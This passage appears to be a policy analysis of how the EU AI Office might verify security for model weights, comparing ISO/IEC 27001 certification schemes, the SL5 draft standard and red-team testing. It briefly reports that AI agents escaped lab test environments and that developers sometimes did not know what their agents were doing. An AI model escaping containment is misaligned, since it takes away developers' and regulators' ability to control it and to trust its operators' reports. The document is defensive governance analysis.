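The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, which must be a mistake, because the press had reported them by 26 August.

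That press report, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, shows that weight theft was one of the subjects. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the EU wanted to know how the companies prevent humans or AI from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. Virkkunen didn't name the recipients, but said some providers hadn't received this request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

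The Commission then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had escaped their test environments that summer, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October. According to Hardwareluxx's summary of that report, *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, the Commission had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. On 6 November it sent both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed since, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. Virkkunen said that all companies had answered the August requests and the AI Office was analysing the replies.

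She also told Portuguese journalists that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) carries the same interview). This is a problem for any scheme that relies on developers to report their own failures. A developer that doesn't notice an agent leaving a test environment might also miss somebody copying its weights.

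The October report raised the question of whether the AI Act covers incidents in tests of unreleased models. Some experts think it doesn't, because the Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. A Commission official thought the Act can apply if a model breaks out and affects the EU market. A developer might use the experts' argument to claim that Article 55 doesn't require it to protect the weights of a model it hasn't released yet. Signatories would find this harder to argue, because in Commitment 6 they promised protection along the entire model lifecycle, and the Code counts development before release as part of that lifecycle.

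The AI Office could ask for the papers behind a certificate without any new law, although public accounts of the requests don't mention ISO/IEC 27001. Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand documents and other information it needs to check compliance. It could request the scope statement, the Statement of Applicability, the risk assessment's entries on weight theft, and the audit report with the auditors' names and hours. A provider that gives false answers risks a fine. The maximum fine for inadequate safeguards is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

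These papers would show the AI Office what the developer decided. They would not change the decisions, and every developer's papers would look different.

### How other authorities build on ISO/IEC 27001

In 2015, Germany's energy regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, issued a catalogue of security requirements for electricity and gas networks. Its core requirement is an ISMS that meets ISO/IEC 27001 and is certified by an independent body (Bundesnetzagentur, *IT-Sicherheitskatalog*, 2015). The requirement applies to every network operator with systems in the catalogue's scope, regardless of size. Operators had until 31 January 2018 to get certified (Bundesnetzagentur, *Catalogue of IT security requirements*).

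The regulator did not accept just any ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. It changed three things:

- The catalogue sets the minimum scope. Comments on the catalogue's planned revision by VKU (2025), an association of municipal utilities, describe an ISMS that must cover at least the area the catalogue defines. An operator can't certify its billing department and leave out the control room.
- The catalogue adds controls. According to TÜV NORD, operators must meet the ordinary ISO/IEC 27001 controls, the catalogue's own additions and those of ISO 27019, a standard for the energy industry with measures for grid control systems.
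- Auditors need extra qualifications. They must complete training that the regulator recognises, on top of the usual rules for certification auditors, as the certification body GUTcert explains in an advertisement for such a course. The certification body itself needs accreditation under a programme written for the catalogue.

The purpose also differs. TÜV NORD describes it as protecting the population's energy supply above all, and not only the operator's own technology. This addresses a weakness of the ordinary certificate, which lets a company weigh a risk by its own losses.

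The German rules are changing. Bundesnetzagentur's *Update to cyber security requirements in the energy sector* (2025) announced a plan to merge the catalogue for networks with the one for energy plants, and to align both more closely with ISO/IEC 27001. BSW's *FAQ zu NIS-2 und KRITIS-Dachgesetz im Energiesektor* (2026), a guide from the German solar industry association, explains that the legal basis has also changed: the regulator now writes the catalogue in consultation with the Federal Office for Information Security, and operators must prove to the regulator that they comply. TÜV NORD's *Kundeninfo Energiewirtschaftsgesetz* says the regulator accepts audits under the old catalogue until the new one appears.

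Belgium, France and the car industry use ISO/IEC 27001 in different ways. Belgium's law of April 2024 implements NIS2, the EU's directive on the cybersecurity of important services. It lets operators of essential services choose between a national framework and ISO/IEC 27001, and those with a suitable certificate are presumed to comply. France requires companies that host health records for others to have HDS certification, which includes ISO/IEC 27001. Carmakers check their suppliers through TISAX, a private scheme that uses the industry's own questionnaire. The questionnaire is based on ISO/IEC 27001, but suppliers don't need the ISO certificate.

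| Scheme | Who fixes the scope | What it adds to ISO/IEC 27001 | Who may audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| German energy catalogue | The regulator sets a minimum | The catalogue's own requirements and the energy industry's controls | Bodies accredited for the catalogue, with specially trained auditors |
| Belgian NIS2 law | The law covers the operator's network and information systems, and the national cybersecurity centre checks the scope | No separate control list for the ISO route, but the law names subjects that measures must cover | Accredited bodies that the national centre has also authorised |
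| French health-data hosting | The rules list hosting activities, and the ISMS must cover those the host performs | Requirements on contracts, where the data is stored and access from outside the EU | Bodies accredited for this certificate |
| TISAX | The scheme provides a standard scope for each site that handles partners' information | The industry's questionnaire, including protection of prototypes | Firms approved by the association that runs the scheme |

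All four schemes control who may audit and limit the company's freedom to choose a convenient scope. TISAX also varies the depth of the check, so a supplier handling ordinary information may only have to assess itself, while one handling highly sensitive information gets a full on-site audit.

But none of them seems to be organised around a named class of attacker. Even the right certificate, with the right scope, doesn't show whether a power company would withstand ten criminals or a hundred state employees. The AI Office could copy most of a scheme for weights from the German model, but it would have to find the classes of attacker elsewhere.

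### A scheme for weights

Such a scheme would keep ISO/IEC 27001 as its base and add five parts.

| Part | What the scheme would require | Gap it closes | Closest existing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Every stored or running copy of the weights, and every system that can read or move them | A certificate that covers products but not training or research | German catalogue |
| Attacker | A class from RAND's scale, named on the certificate | Two developers with the same certificate and very different assumptions | Third draft of the Code |
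| Controls | A mandatory list with measurable limits | A Statement of Applicability in which "yes" can describe a weak control | German catalogue, RAND's benchmarks |
| Auditors | Specialists who understand AI clusters, approved for this scheme | Auditors who accept a setting without knowing what it leaves open | German catalogue |
| Attack testing | Regular attempts to reach a dummy weight file | Audits that never try to defeat the controls | Tests of EU financial firms |

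The Code's registry of weight copies could define the certificate's scope. The certificate would refer to a dated version of the registry, which the developer would keep confidential, instead of describing the scope as "the ISMS supporting the API". Auditors would look for unregistered copies, for example by searching the storage systems for very large files. Before loading weights onto a new training cluster, the developer would have to add the cluster to the registry and tell the certification body.

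Copies of the weights on other companies' machines are the hardest to cover. A cloud company would need a certificate under the same scheme, and it and the developer would have to sign a list that assigns each control to one of them. An evaluator with a dozen staff might never manage this. It would then have to test the model on the developer's systems, which protects the weights but gives the developer more influence over the test. The Code already seems to address part of this problem, since it forbids developers to store or analyse an evaluator's test runs without permission.

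The choice of attacker is the most important part and the most political. An auditor can judge whether a system would probably stop an OC3 attacker, but not whether the public should accept a model that only an OC4 attacker could steal. The AI Office could therefore set a minimum attacker class for each level of dangerous capability, and auditors would check the defences against that class. The scheme would treat a defence below the minimum as a nonconformity, so the developer could no longer accept the risk of theft by such an attacker on commercial grounds.

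The AI Office might lack the authority to do this by itself. Guidance looks like the quickest route, because signatories recognise that the Code must be interpreted in line with AI Office guidance. But the drafters removed a minimum of SL3 from the final Code, so providers would have good reason to object if guidance restored it. A formal revision would be safer. The experts who chaired the drafting recommended regular reviews, such as every two years, which would put the first in mid-2027.

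The scheme could apply the Code's rule on substitute measures to its list of controls. The list could then include specific numbers without forcing every developer to build the same system. It might limit outgoing data to 5% of the weights a year, RAND's example for SL4. A developer that needs a higher limit would have to show how it would stop a thief from using the extra allowance.

The scheme's approved auditors would still have a commercial interest in keeping their clients. The AI Office could reduce this problem by assigning a certification body to each developer, or by making developers change bodies every three years. Assigning bodies is the stronger remedy, but it would work only if there were enough qualified ones.

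### What attack tests can establish

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires certain large financial firms to have specialists attack their live systems, usually at least every three years, and financial authorities check what the test covers. A scheme for model weights could work the same way. The AI Office would receive the full report and approve the targets, so that a developer couldn't offer only its best-defended system for testing.

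A successful attack is strong evidence that the defences are inadequate, but a failed attack shows much less. Suppose a class of attacker has a 10% chance of success in each operation, and the red teams are as good as the attackers. A single team would fail 90% of the time, so its failure would hardly distinguish this developer from a much safer one. To be 95% confident that the chance is below 10%, the AI Office would need 29 independent failures in a row, because 0.9 to the power of 29 is just under 0.05. No developer will pay for 29 full attacks, and the system would have changed long before the last one.

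Tests are more useful if some of them start with inside access. One team could begin with an engineer's login, another with control of a server next to the weight store, and a third with an AI agent's permissions. Each test then checks one layer of the defences, assuming the earlier ones have failed. If a team with control of the neighbouring server can take only 0.02% of the weight file before staff stop it, the AI Office gains evidence about the inner defences that it could not get from a team that never got past the outer ones.

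### Starting from the attacker

The alternative to adding an attacker to a general standard is to start with a specific attacker and write the controls for it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) does this for RAND's highest security level. This version 0.1 draft comes from the industry task force that Thiergart co-leads. Its threat model is RAND's OC5, so a company has little room to choose which attacker it must defend against.

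The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US control catalogue, which means it keeps the catalogue's wording and fills in values left to each organisation. For example, the catalogue requires two people to approve certain actions but lets each organisation define which ones. Under the draft, these should include operations on the most sensitive models and their encryption keys, and at least one approver must come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. Organisations still choose any values the draft does not supply.

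The design has two layers. The outer layer is a network with no connection to the outside world, where the developer does its research and training. The inner layer is a set of "Weight Enclaves" that hold the weights. Each enclave sits within a single building and runs only tested and signed code. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave over the network, and anything larger has to travel on encrypted disks. AI agents run experiments outside the enclaves, in confined environments.

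The buildings follow US rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. They are shielded against radio signals that might leak data, contain no wireless devices, and have windows only where safety rules require them. Visitors pass through two interlocking doors, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Annex A, as ordinarily read, would require very little of this.

The draft also shows how far the industry is from this level. Memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, depends on the machine's main processor rather than the AI chip itself, and commercial chip makers' threat models exclude physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, and whether encryption can protect long-distance links between enclaves against states. If it can't, training one model across several distant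 data centres may become impractical.

| | Extended ISO/IEC 27001 scheme | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A class set according to the model's capabilities | Always OC5 |
| Weights covered | Every copy of every model under the EU duty | Models that the developer designates |
| Controls | Still to be written | Detailed, but only for measures that take years to prepare |
| Who checks | Outside auditors and red teams | The developer's own security chief or site security manager accredits the buildings |
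| Models that serve customers online | Included | Not in the isolated network as described |
| Earliest full use | Perhaps 2029 | Goal of 2028 or 2029 |

The SL5 draft is specific about attackers and controls, where ISO/IEC 27001 is too general. But the draft lets developers choose which models it covers, and for buildings it replaces a government's accreditation with the developer's own. ISO/IEC 27001 has certification bodies, accreditation and yearly audits, so a regulator could extend the ISO scheme and use the SL5 draft as the source of controls for its top class.

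The draft would not help much with most models on sale today. The EU duty covers models that answer customers over the internet, and a network without outside connections can't serve those customers. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a developer whose AI systems do most of its research internally. For commercial models, RAND's SL3 and SL4 benchmarks are closer to what a regulator could demand.

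Choosing NIST's catalogue also leaves open which attacker the controls should protect against. NIST is writing its own overlays for AI, starting with a concept paper in August 2025. Its outline for one kind of system (NIST, 2026) assumes that the organisation already has the catalogue's "moderate impact" controls, while the SL5 overlay is meant to build on a US military baseline for classified information. Two organisations using different overlays on the same catalogue can therefore end up with very different protection, just as two organisations with ISO/IEC 27001 certificates can.

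### Cost, time and people

The checks would be cheap by this industry's standards. For the developer with 1,000 people in scope, the initial audit lasts 18.5 auditor-days. Adding ten days for specialists and 200 person-days for a red team brings the total to 228.5 days, which would cost about $457,000 at an assumed $2,000 a day. That is 0.6% of the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train, and later models have cost more. The expensive part is the protection itself, such as separate buildings, special hardware and slower research. If the AI Office took a strict view of "adequate", developers would have to pay for much of that whatever document they used to prove it.

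Duplicated audits are a more serious objection. A developer may already have audits for ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2. If the EU, the US and the UK each added a scheme for weights, the same engineers would spend much of their time explaining the same systems to different auditors. Each additional auditor would also learn how the defences work, and the registry of copies would be very useful to a thief. A single audit accepted by several authorities would be cheaper and safer, which favours building on an international standard, even a weak one.

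Almost any other approach would be faster than a certification scheme for weights. German network operators had about two and a half years between the catalogue's publication and the deadline for certificates. On the same timetable, a scheme for weights published in January 2027 would be in full use in mid-2029, and the most capable models will have changed several times by then. The AI Office can't wait that long, so it would need to start with document requests and individual red-team reports and turn them into a scheme later.

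The strongest protection takes a long time to prepare. The SL5 task force published its draft early because developers can't add shielded buildings or redesigned chips on short notice. It wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. If a regulator demanded OC5 protection only once a model was dangerous enough to need it, the protection would come years too late. The scheme's top class might therefore have to certify preparations, such as a finished building or a contract with a chip maker, long before anyone could certify the result.

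The number of available specialists may be the tightest limit. The chairs of the Code's security chapter assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk duties. A yearly red-team exercise of 200 person-days at each would take 1,000 to 3,000 person-days, or roughly 5 to 14 full-time specialists. Europe can find that many, but an exercise of this size is closer to an OC3 operation than to a state's. Fully replicating an OC4 operation needs 100 people for a year, so testing each provider once every three years would occupy between 170 and 500 people full-time. By comparison, the chairs thought the AI Office should have 200 staff for the whole AI Act.

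Hiring would solve only part of the problem. People who know how states steal secrets mostly work, or have worked, for states, and the methods that make OC5 so capable are secret. Thiergart and colleagues accept that government involvement may be necessary, at least for vetting staff. For the leading American developers, that would mean the US government, and some of what it did to protect or test the weights would probably be classified. The Code lets providers redact their reports where national security law requires it. As a developer's protection against the strongest states improved, the AI Office might be able to check less of it for itself.
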